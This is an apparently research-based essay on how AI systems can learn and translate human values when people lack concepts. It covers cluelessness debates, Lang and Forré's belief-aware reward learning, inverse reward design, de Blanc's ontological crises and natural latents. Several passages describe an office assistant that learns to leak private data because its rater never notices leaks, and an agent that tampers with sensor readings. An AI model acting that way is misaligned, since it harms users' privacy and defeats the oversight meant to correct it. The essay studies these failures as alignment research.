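DiGiovanni argues that giving the catch-all a particular number, as a defender of *u*\*(*x*) might propose, would be arbitrary. Evidence can support at most a range, and one action is better than another only if it is worth more on every reasonable estimate. Suppose we can say only that *x* is worth between −1 and 1. The new medicine is then worth between 0.36 and 0.76, while the old one is worth 0.5, so neither is better. They are not equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to the new medicine would make it better, but raising its chance of success from 0.56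 to 0.58 only moves its range to between 0.38 and 0.78, which still includes 0.5.

DiGiovanni argues that having no reason to expect more unknown good effects than bad ones, or the reverse, does not show that they cancel out on average. Each discovery is also evidence about the effects still unknown, so even someone who began by expecting an exact balance would soon expect more of one than the other. That seems right, although it does not show how large the imbalance would be.

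In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, ran a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it attracted 76 essays and that the judges' minds "have not been significantly changed". (DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.)

The winning essay was Thornley (2026), *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Thornley accepts that people can only estimate values within a range, but denies that this makes every pair of actions incomparable. Suppose there are two reasonable estimates. Action A is worth 10 on the first and 0 on the second, action B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and action C is worth 4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both estimates, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B does, because its expected value is 5 on each.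 So there is a reason to prefer the coin toss to C, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong. Thornley recommends ruling out actions like C, which are not best on any estimate, and choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one estimate.

The logic is convincing, but the practical advice is less so. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, objected that an action can be the best on one estimate and terrible on the others, so being best on one is a very weak reason to choose it. Such vague estimates also make it hard to tell which actions are best on at least one of them.

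The philosopher Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticises the all-or-nothing rule. If a thousand reasonable estimates favour an action and one does not, the rule makes the comparison indeterminate, and dropping that one estimate makes it determinate again. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) proposes that one action can be better than another to a degree. One candidate measure divides the distance between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The new medicine's range has a midpoint of 0.56 and a half-width of 0.2, and the old medicine is worth exactly 0.5, so the new one is better to degree 0.06/0.2 = 0.3.

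Clifton pointed out that adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse this measure's verdict. Vinding's own numbers show how, using four reasonable estimates and a background worth −1, −1, 1 and 1:

| | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 | Estimate 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
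| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

Adding the background switches the higher midpoint from A to B, although the difference between them on each estimate stays the same. Vinding argues that this may be acceptable because the background changes what people should expect in total. That is hard to accept if the measure is supposed to show which action does more good. But Vinding does not insist on this measure, and the objection to the all-or-nothing rule does not depend on it. DiGiovanni's main reply is that the ends of the ranges are too vague to show which midpoint is higher. If so, degrees of betterness would be indeterminate too.

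The other runner-up, writing as "Impartial Partially", starts from individual people instead of the total. On this view, if an action is better for one person, and nobody can tell whether it is better or worse for anyone else, then only that person has a complaint, and that complaint should decide the matter. DiGiovanni found this promising but doubted it would help with real choices. A donation to a malaria charity will probably be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how those effects balance.

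Other replies question how different unawareness is from ordinary ignorance. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, describes unawareness as a calculation someone has not yet done with facts they already had. This describes oversights well, but the patient cannot work out the third effect from what they know. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the argument to radical scepticism about the external world, which people reject though they cannot refute it to a sceptic's satisfaction. The comparison is less persuasive for the far future, because people constantly get feedback about the world around them but none about how their actions will turn out in a thousand years.

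### The patient's own life

DiGiovanni does not extend the argument to everyday decisions. On this view, people can trust their judgement about a choice if they understand how its consequences come about and have a record of success with similar choices. When they have neither, the comparison may depend on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details, and if it does, they should suspend judgement. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that the boundary between these cases is unclear.

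For a single choice, the line can be fairly clear even if there is no general rule. If experience with similar drugs suggests that an unknown effect would be worth between −0.2 and 0.1 to the patient, the new medicine is worth between 0.52 and 0.58, and is better than the existing one across that whole range. The value of *x* is still imprecise, but this does not affect the choice. With the wider range of −1 to 1, the imprecision could change which medicine is better. This is less likely for a drug that works in a familiar way, but may well be the case for a drug unlike any before it.

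Even in the second position, the patient can have a good reason to choose. In a 2019 online discussion of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's paper *Maximal Cluelessness*, someone suggested that the same kind of argument would undermine self-interested decisions, such as not walking blindly into a road. Max Daniel replied that people ordinarily avoid doing so because they already prefer not to be hit by a car, and this reason does not depend on adding up every later consequence. Similarly, a patient who dreads unknown effects has a reason to take the old medicine, whatever those effects would have been like. DiGiovanni's argument therefore does not undermine *u*\*(*x*) as a record of the patient's attitude.

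The argument does apply to an adviser that treats *u*\*(*x*) as an estimate of how well the patient's life will go. For the third effect, the adviser has a definite outcome in mind and could try to predict how the patient would judge it after learning about it. For effects that neither of them can conceive, the adviser can ask how much the patient fears them, but it cannot learn from the answer how bad they would be.

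## What can an AI learn about values from a person who lacks some of its concepts?

To predict how the patient would judge the third effect, the adviser has to start from what the patient has chosen, rated or said. Systems that learn preferences usually describe each outcome by its features, which are properties a person might care about. Each feature has a strength in each outcome, and a weight that represents how much the person likes or dislikes it. The system calculates an outcome's value by multiplying each feature's strength by its weight and adding the results. It looks for the weights that best fit the person's ratings or choices.

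This goes wrong in a predictable way when a feature never crosses the person's mind. Suppose an AI assistant does office work for someone who rates each result. Only two features matter: whether the task is done and whether private data leaked along the way. The person never notices the leaks:

| What happened | What the person thinks happened | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Task not done | Task not done | 0 |
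| Task done | Task done | 1 |
| Task done and data leaked | Task done | 1 |

A system that assumes the person saw everything will infer from the second row that "done" has a weight of 1. In the third row, the weights on "done" and "leaked" must also add up to 1, so "leaked" gets a weight of 0. Someone who saw the leak and did not mind would have given the same ratings.

Asking for choices instead of ratings does not help. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person picks outcome A over outcome B with probability

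*e*^*V*(A) / (*e*^*V*(A) + *e*^*V*(B))

where *V* is the value of each outcome. If A and B differ only in a leak that the person does not notice, they will pick each about half the time. The system will conclude that *V*(A) and *V*(B) are equal, which again gives "leaked" a weight of 0. An assistant trained on these weights has no reason to avoid leaks, and will cause one whenever that makes the task slightly more likely to get done.

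### Allowing for mistaken beliefs

One remedy is to infer what the person believed as well as what they wanted. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for people walking to a restaurant. Its program considers many possible walkers, each with their own preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation, and calculates how well each would explain the observed route. Suppose someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. They may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The route suggests that they like noodles if they believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

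Allowing for such errors can reverse a conclusion about what someone prefers. When a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the program still gave a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the café, because giving in to temptation explained the pattern better than a taste for doughnuts did. But Evans and colleagues represent ignorance as a probability distribution over known states. This captures uncertainty and error but not unawareness, because even a walker who is wrong about the noodle shop has considered whether it is open.

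*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies a similar idea to people who rate the behaviour of AI systems. It cites an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A system with a model of these people's beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than hovering near it.

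Their model has four parts:

- The features are the things the person cares about, such as "done" and "leaked".
- The true strengths are how far each feature is present in what actually happened. For a finished task with a leak, they are (1, 1).
- The believed strengths are how far the person thinks each feature is present, given what they observed. For someone who missed the leak, they are (1, 0).
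- The weights are how much the person likes or dislikes each feature.

If λ(*f*) is the true strength of feature *f*, ε(*f*) its believed strength and *r*(*f*) its weight, then

- true value = Σ λ(*f*)*r*(*f*)
- rating = Σ ε(*f*)*r*(*f*)

with both sums taken over all the features. The same weights appear in both lines, so the system can work them out from the ratings and then use them to value what really happened. Believed strengths can be wrong because the person saw only part of what happened, or because they saw all of it and could not judge it, as when a non-expert reads a flawed mathematical proof. At this stage, Lang and Forré assume that the system already knows everything except the weights.

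A few ratings can then be enough. In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Story 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Story 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Story 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply a weight of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. The system can now predict how much Alice would like any other story it can describe in these terms.

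### What the ratings leave open

In the office example, the believed strengths are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0). The ratings still fix the weight on "done" at 1, but the weight on "leaked", *w*, could be anything, because the person never believed there was a leak. A finished task with a leak is worth 1 + *w*. Leaving *w* undetermined is an improvement on the first analysis, which set it to 0.

Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the set of changes in the values of real outcomes that can result from changing the weights without changing any rating. In symbols, the ambiguity is Λ(ker ℰ ∩ 𝒱), where ℰ turns weights into ratings and Λ turns weights into true values. The kernel, ker ℰ, contains the weight changes that have no effect on any rating, and 𝒱 contains the weights that prior knowledge allows.

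A model with no ambiguity is called "complete". A model is complete if the true strengths of every possible outcome can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed strengths. No combination of (0, 0) and (1, 0) makes (1, 1), so the office model is incomplete. Prior knowledge can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Suppose Alice had not rated story 3. The system could still work out her weight for scariness if it knew that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

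The person does not have to notice every leak. Suppose they spot one in a fourth result and rate it −4. Then 1 + *w* = −4, so *w* is −5, and the system can conclude that the result with the unnoticed leak was also worth −4, although the person rated it 1. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which a programmer misses a security flaw in one piece of code but catches one in another.

This correction depends on knowing which leak the person missed. A system that assumed they had noticed both leaks would have ratings of 1 and −4 for what looked like the same outcome. The least-squares estimate would be −1.5, which puts *w* at −2.5 and makes leaks seem half as bad as the person thinks they are.

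### Using an AI model to stand in for the person's concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, let alone of what they believe about each one. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model could replace the true one. They say a model "covers" the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true one allows. Its features can differ from the person's. It is enough that some fixed linear formula would translate them into the person's features, for both the true and the believed strengths, even if nobody knows the formula. If a covering model is also complete, it gives the right values for all outcomes.

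They suggest building one from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. Its features would be the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Research with sparse autoencoders, which translate these activations into features people can interpret, gives some reason to expect a linear formula exists. One version of the model would take the full record of what happened as input. Another would stand in for the person's beliefs. The system would fit weights that predict the person's ratings from the second version's activations, then apply the same weights to the first version's activations.

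The difficulty is to make the second version miss what the person misses. Lang and Forré have three suggestions, and they call this the most speculative part of the proposal:

- Show the foundation model only what the person saw.
- Tell it to think about the input like a typical human evaluator.
- Use a copy from earlier in its training, which might have similar blind spots.

The first suggestion works when the person only lacks information, but not when they lack a concept, because they may have seen all the evidence of a leak without recognising it. The foundation model would detect the leak from the same evidence, and the system would again explain the high rating by giving "leaked" a weight of 0.

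The second has a similar weakness. Lang and Forré point out that a model may imitate a person's answers while its internal activations still represent the truth, and the weights would be fitted to those activations. An early copy of the model might really lack the concept, but there is no particular reason to expect its gaps to match those of one patient. The same weights would also work on both the early and later versions only if their activations meant the same things. Lang and Forré report no experiments on any of the three.

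### When the person has no such concept

In the programming example, the programmer knows what a security flaw is but has failed to spot one. Lang and Forré's model describes this case well, but it is less clear how to describe someone who has no idea that data can leak.

One option is to keep "leaked" on the list of features and set its believed strength to 0 in every case. The weight then stays undetermined however many results the person rates, because completeness requires any bad feature that can occur to be one the person sometimes believes is present. Another option is to take the features to be the person's own concepts, as the theory officially does, and leave "leaked" out. The only feature is then "done", its weight is 1, and the model is complete. The same ratings therefore support three different conclusions:

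| How the system describes the person | Weight on "leaked" | Value of "done and leaked" |
|---|---|---|
| Notices leaks | 0 | 1 |
| Could recognise a leak, but never has | undetermined | 1 + *w* |
| Has no concept of a leak, so the feature is left out | none | 1 |

The last row is the most worrying. The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that the ratings determine the value of every outcome the person can currently distinguish. A leak does not change the value because the model cannot represent leaks. So a model can be proven complete and still be seriously wrong about what the person would want if they understood more.

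A foundation model that can represent leaks would avoid this false certainty. It can cover the one-feature model, but it leaves the value at 1 + *w* if its stand-in for the person never represents a leak. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, and they treat this as a drawback. Here the extra ambiguity is useful because it shows where the person's ratings are no guide.

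This warning is easy to overlook in practice because learning methods usually return a single set of weights, and many default to small weights when the data do not determine them, which sets *w* to 0. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recommended keeping a full probability distribution over what people might want instead of a single estimate. Dragan added that this does not help when feedback is systematically biased. With the office ratings, for example, if the system wrongly assumes that the person notices leaks, even a full distribution will concentrate around *w* = 0 as ratings accumulate.

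### Reading a stated goal as evidence about foreseen cases

The system still has to act when a weight is undetermined. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers an influential earlier answer to this problem. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt. She hasn't considered that there might be lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward exactly as written drives straight into the lava.

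Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, so that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. There was no lava in training. A designer who hates lava and one who does not mind it would therefore have been equally likely to write this reward, and the robot should remain as uncertain about lava as it was before reading it.

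The robot then plans cautiously, avoiding routes whose value depends heavily on unknowns. For the office assistant, suppose *w* could be anywhere between −5 and 1. Finishing the task with a leak is then worth between −4 and 2. If a slower method causes no leak and is worth 0.8 for certain, a cautious assistant will use it.

In simulations, this approach did much better than taking the reward literally. It kept the robot out of the lava even when the robot had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. This is encouraging for the present problem because neither Alice's instructions nor the robot's list of terrain types included lava. The robot only needed its readings to differ from those in training.

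Caution can lead the adviser to reject a better option, however, because unfamiliar things can also be good. If the adviser thinks *u*, the utility of the third effect, could be anywhere from −100 to 100, the new medicine is worth between 44 and 84, and the old one is worth 60. A planner that judges each option by its worst case will always recommend the old medicine. If the patient would have put the third effect at 50, the new medicine would have been worth 74 to them, 14 more than the old one. Caution gives even less guidance when every option has unfamiliar effects.

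Another important difference between Alice and the patient is that Alice knows what lava is and would have penalised it if she had thought of it. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), allows the true reward to include things that the designer's written reward could not express, but still describes it as a reward "which the designer knows implicitly". That description fits an oversight much better than it fits an effect the designer has no concept of.

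Dragan's own example is closer to that case. An AI system has learned to maximise the happiness its users experience, and new science later makes it possible to build glasses that make the world look wonderful. Nothing like these glasses existed during training, so the system never learned that they would be bad. Dragan then hesitates over whether they would be, saying "maybe we would want that."

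### Finding the feature that is missing

A system could try to find out which features its data have missed, instead of being cautious about everything unfamiliar. Much of the research on this starts from the opposite problem, in which the person has a concept that the robot lacks. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that the features a robot starts with limit the rewards it can learn, because any finite list leaves out some things a person might care about.

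*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) describes a robot that detects when none of its existing features can explain a person's correction. The robot then asks to be taught the missing feature. The person guides the robot from situations where the feature is strong to situations where it is weak, and the robot learns to measure the feature from those movements. With a physical robot arm and in a simulated user study, this took less data than relearning the whole task from demonstrations and generalized better to new situations. However, the method depends on the person noticing that something is wrong, so someone with no concept of a leak will never correct the assistant for causing one.

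Merker and colleagues use a different signal, which does not require the person to object. A feature, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, varies less from one demonstration to the next when people pay attention to it. The robot compares how much each feature varies with what simulations predict for a person who is attending to it and for one who is not. It then names the features that seem neglected and asks for new demonstrations.

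In a study of 12 people with a real robot arm, the robot's performance score rose by 0.021 on average when it named a feature and asked for new demonstrations. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it would do. Most of the benefit came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. Once it had named a feature, people were presumably attending to that feature, so the robot gave their demonstrations more weight as evidence about it. Without this adjustment, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. This is modest evidence for Lang and Forré's point that a system learns more from people if it has an accurate model of what they have in mind.

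An unrecognised leak would probably also vary a lot between demonstrations, so this test could flag it, but only if the leak first passed a filter. To avoid wasting people's time, the robot uses a language model to decide which features matter. The model is instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to have clearly bad results, and to discard it if the answer is unclear. Nobody expects bad results from ignoring something they cannot conceive of, so the filter is likely to remove such features.

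The later study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, uses a less strict version of the filter. The robot starts with firm estimates of the weights for features that people taught well, no assumptions about the weights for neglected ones, and fairly firm estimates near zero for apparently irrelevant ones. In simulations this beat the standard method by 13 per cent after five questions. A feature like the third effect would probably go into the last group, so the robot would start out nearly assuming that people are indifferent to it. A filter based on how much a feature changes what physically happens might be safer, but people would have to answer more questions about things that do not matter.

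The simulations also revealed a problem with asking about one feature at a time. When only one feature was neglected and the simulated person attended to nothing else, performance improved at first and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how that feature compared with the others. One real participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. If the adviser wants to know *u*, it therefore has to ask how the third effect compares with success and failure, and not just whether the patient would dislike it. Even then, the question is useful only if the patient understands what the third effect is. (Whether to tell the patient first and then ask is partly a question about deference.)

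### Is there a weight to find?

The adviser may be able to infer some of what it needs from values the patient already has. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that human values have a rational structure, so a system can infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. Suppose a data leak matters to someone only because it gives thieves a one-in-ten chance of emptying their bank account, an outcome they would value at −50. The leak is then worth −5 to them, even if they have never heard of data leaks. Similarly, if the third effect would stop the patient from working, and the adviser knows how much work means to them, the adviser can estimate that part of *u*.

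This works best when the new thing matters only as a means to something familiar. If the third effect is also a new kind of experience, its consequences for work and sleep do not capture what it is like to have it. The adviser must also match the patient's idea of work to its own more detailed picture of the world, which raises the problem of translating between ontologies.

Most of the methods above also assume that the person has a complete set of values, even if they cannot state it. An alternative view is that people have many partial models of the world, with clear preferences within each one, and that a complete set of values has to be put together from these. Suppose someone tells an AI system that they want money, and confirms this when asked again. If the system assumes that people know their full values, it can start maximising money. If it assumes that the answer came from a partial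 model, it will ask about unusual cases, such as being rich when there is nothing to buy and everyone hates you. The person was using "money" to mean several things that normally go together, and had never had to choose between them.

The inverse reward design experiments include a simple version of this. Two of the robot's sensors always agreed in training, but in the test, one sensor read some squares as grass while the other read them as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally followed whichever sensor that reward happened to use. The other robot was uncertain which sensor the designer had meant, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

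The patient's idea of "failure" also combines two things, not being cured and staying as they are now, and the third effect separates them. A patient who says "I just want whatever is most likely to cure me" may be sincere, but has not yet had a reason to decide which part of failure they mind. On the partial-models view, there may be no hidden value of *u* for better questions to uncover. The patient would have to form a view while answering, and the adviser's description of the third effect could influence that view.

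## Can values be carried over when the picture of the world changes?

The patient cares about being cured and being able to work, but the adviser's model may contain neither concept. It might describe the patient's body as the concentrations of thousands of molecules and predict the effects of both medicines very well without any variable for "able to work". Before the adviser can use the patient's values, it has to work out which states in its model count as being able to work. A single agent faces the same problem when it replaces its model with a better one.

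### A goal defined in an outdated model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose programmer defined its utility function over the states of its model of the world. When the agent adopts a more accurate model with different states, the utility function assigns them no values. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and a quantum model may not mention them at all, so an agent that switches to such a model cannot tell which states meet its goal.

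A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what the agent does to the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent might tamper with.

De Blanc's own method translates the old utility function, *U*, by finding a map φ from new states to old ones. Each new state *s* gets the utility of its old counterpart, *U*(φ(*s*)). When a new state resembles several old ones, φ divides the probability among them, and the new state gets the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

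To find φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. From any state of the new model, the agent can predict the result of an action directly. It can also translate the state into the old model with φ, predict the result there, and translate the answer back with a second map, φ⁻¹. With good maps, these two predictions are nearly the same for every action. The maps should also work in the opposite direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total divergence.

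In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, with the utilities that follow from the agent's goal. The last row shows what would happen if the agent had valued the four old squares at 0, 10, 20 and 30 instead:

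| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old counterpart | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if only the right end matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the old squares were worth 0, 10, 20 and 30 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

The agent should therefore stand on square 5, which agrees with most people's intuition. De Blanc admits that square 4 is also a possible answer, if a slightly strained one, because it is three moves from the left end, as the old right end was. Which answer is better depends on why anyone wanted the agent at the right end. The method doesn't take this into account, because it matches the models by their structure alone and doesn't use the utilities.

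De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the old squares, each of which comes back as itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But the middle square of the new corridor comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.28, and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. The old model has no counterpart for this extra square, so the translation spreads it over the squares on each side.

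De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too long for large ones, and does not cover agents whose sensors or possible movements change. For the patient, the averaging is a more serious limitation, because an average of old utilities cannot be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst. With success at 100 and failure at 0, any map of this kind must put *u*, the utility of the third effect, somewhere between 0 and 100. The new medicine therefore comes out between 64 and 84 and always beats the old one, which is worth 60. This is wrong for a patient who would put the third effect at −50, and no improvement in the search for φ could correct it. (The linear translations of Lang and Forré are not averages, so they can leave this range, but they still describe everything in terms of features the person already has.)

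### Valuing what nobody can observe

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a similar difficulty between a person and an AI system trying to help them. People mostly value latent variables, which are things they infer instead of observing directly. Another person's happiness is latent because others see only the smile. People want these things to be true, not just to believe them. Someone can hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out.

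An AI system might try to learn such values by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. Suppose that in some worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. Most pictures of these worlds do not show it, so people rank them as highly as pictures of peaceful worlds. A few show news reports of mass graves, and people rank those low. The system may infer that people object to the news coverage rather than to the genocide.

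Asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead would help only if they could predict the consequences, and some actions would not fit into their model of the world at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might have made no sense to premodern people. Observing people's choices can miss some of their values, because a person choosing between two options only has to consider what differs between them. Someone may value the happiness of a stranger in another country, but if nothing they do affects that stranger, none of their choices will show it.

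In all these cases, there is at least a fact about the latent variable for the system to discover. Wentworth's harder case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The system will predict poorly if it adopts this person's model of the world, but its own model contains no ghosts to make happier. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means when nothing matches exactly.

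Even a good match might not be enough to train a system. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its camera and laser measurements to a human. The human and the AI receive the same data, but the AI may be much better at working out the size and shape of the objects measured. The developers cannot directly reward it for getting the shapes right, because they do not know the shapes and the training objective can depend only on what they observe.

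A review published alongside Wentworth's post proposes treating the person's original model as a fixed outline with many details left open. Any more detailed theory of the world must come with a map onto this outline, and the map carries utilities over to the new theory, as in de Blanc's method. The lattice of state spaces has the same structure, since every richer state projects onto a poorer one. But if the outline contains only "the ghosts are happy" and "the ghosts are unhappy", a world without ghosts has to map onto one of them, even though neither describes it correctly.

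### Several reasonable translations

Demski (2021) points out in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* that the simplest version of the ghost case is harmless. If there are no ghosts, then no ghosts are unhappy, and the person can stop worrying. The case also poses little difficulty if the person already has a settled idea of how they would live without ghosts, because the AI system could learn that too.

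Demski therefore makes the belief more important. You and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors. This is your explanation for why people should be honest and hard-working, and why they should not murder their relatives. If you found out that there were no ghosts, you would no longer know what was right. You would eventually settle on something, but at present you would not trust that reaction to be a good one. Demski lists three ways in which you might respond:

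- You could drop the explanation and keep the values, so that lying is still wrong.
- You could drop everything you had justified by appealing to ghosts. You would still enjoy beauty, physical pleasure and dancing, but would care much less about truth, family or hard work.
- You could go through your values one by one, keeping those you would have held anyway and dropping those that the belief in ghosts had distorted.

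Even with a complete record of your past behaviour, a system could not determine how much you would value honesty if you stopped believing in ghosts. Suppose you believed that the ghosts of your ancestors were happy exactly when their descendants were honest, and you valued an honest life at 10 and a dishonest one at 0. The 10 could be entirely for honesty, entirely for the ghosts' happiness, or 6 for honesty and 4 for the ghosts. All three fit every judgement you ever made, because in your model honesty and the ghosts' happiness always occurred together. Without ghosts, honesty is worth 10, 0 or 6, depending on which of the three is correct.

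Most real values probably have more support than a single belief. People who honour their ancestors usually also love their families, and would go on loving them if they lost the belief behind the practice. A single discovery is therefore unlikely to leave someone with no values to go on. It is still unclear what should happen to the values that did depend mainly on the lost belief, and the person who held them may not have an answer yet either.

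Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI system might model all of these links in detail without having a variable for depression itself. It should still try to help people who want to be rid of depression, and it should certainly not try to convince them that they have been cured. It also should not go back to their cruder model, which would make it worse at treating them.

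Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but objects that the most faithful translation available may still be a bad one, in which case the system should recognise this and reject it. De Blanc's program instead returns its best map however poor it is, though the disagreement remaining after its search could at least serve as a warning. Demski would prefer the system to use models that people believe track what they care about, as someone might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of their depression over their own.

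### When two models are certain to share a concept

Two models can make the same predictions but have completely different internal structures, a point that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. So two agents who agree perfectly about what will happen may still be unable to translate each other's concepts. In practice, though, people understand one another quite well, and children learn new words from a handful of examples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the related hypothesis that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which a translation must exist.

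They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each of them explains the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ with a latent variable of their own. Alice's variable, Λ (lambda), is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once someone knows Λ, learning *X*₁ gives them no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
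- Redundancy: anyone can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone. In symbols, *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where *H* is the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.)

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates this with a collection of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips. Height and colour are correlated across the whole collection but not within either species, so species mediates between them. Species is also redundant, since either height or colour is enough to reveal it. Bob might call the plants "snarks" and "boojums" and draw the boundaries at slightly different heights, but his categories would pick out almost the same plants.

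Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob could use to explain the connection. Bob's variable mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it must contain all the information they share. That information includes Λ, because Λ can be worked out from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can therefore work out Λ.

They also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his variable, because someone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more from it about *X*₂. The guarantee must hold for every possible Bob, including this one, so *X*₁ alone must determine Λ. By the same argument, *X*₂ alone must also determine Λ, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

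### Two batches of coin tosses

Few real variables meet both conditions exactly, so the theorems allow for errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. At first she considers every value of the coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, equally likely. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, because someone who knew it would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. But it is not redundant, because no finite number of tosses reveals the bias exactly.

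The side that comes up more often is much easier to recover. (Wentworth and Lorell use the median toss, which is the same thing apart from ties.) The two batches nearly always agree on it unless the bias is very close to one half. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, the uncertainty that remains after learning the mediating variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

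The bound holds for any variable that explains why the batches resemble each other. Even if Bob thinks only in odds of heads against tails and has no concept of bias, his odds still determine almost perfectly which side came up more often. He can therefore find Alice a coin that favours heads if she wants one.

However, the winning side is not itself a natural latent, because it omits most of the information the batches share. By a rough calculation, they share about 3.9 bits, and the winning side accounts for only about 0.9. A rounded value of the bias captures much more. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* makes this point about a die, whose bias "to reasonable precision" can be worked out from either of two batches of 1,000 rolls. The rounded bias is the smallest summary of everything that can be learned about one batch from the other, and also the largest piece of information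 that can be learned from either batch alone. A rounded bias of 0.6 and rounded odds of 3 to 2 are therefore two descriptions of the same thing.

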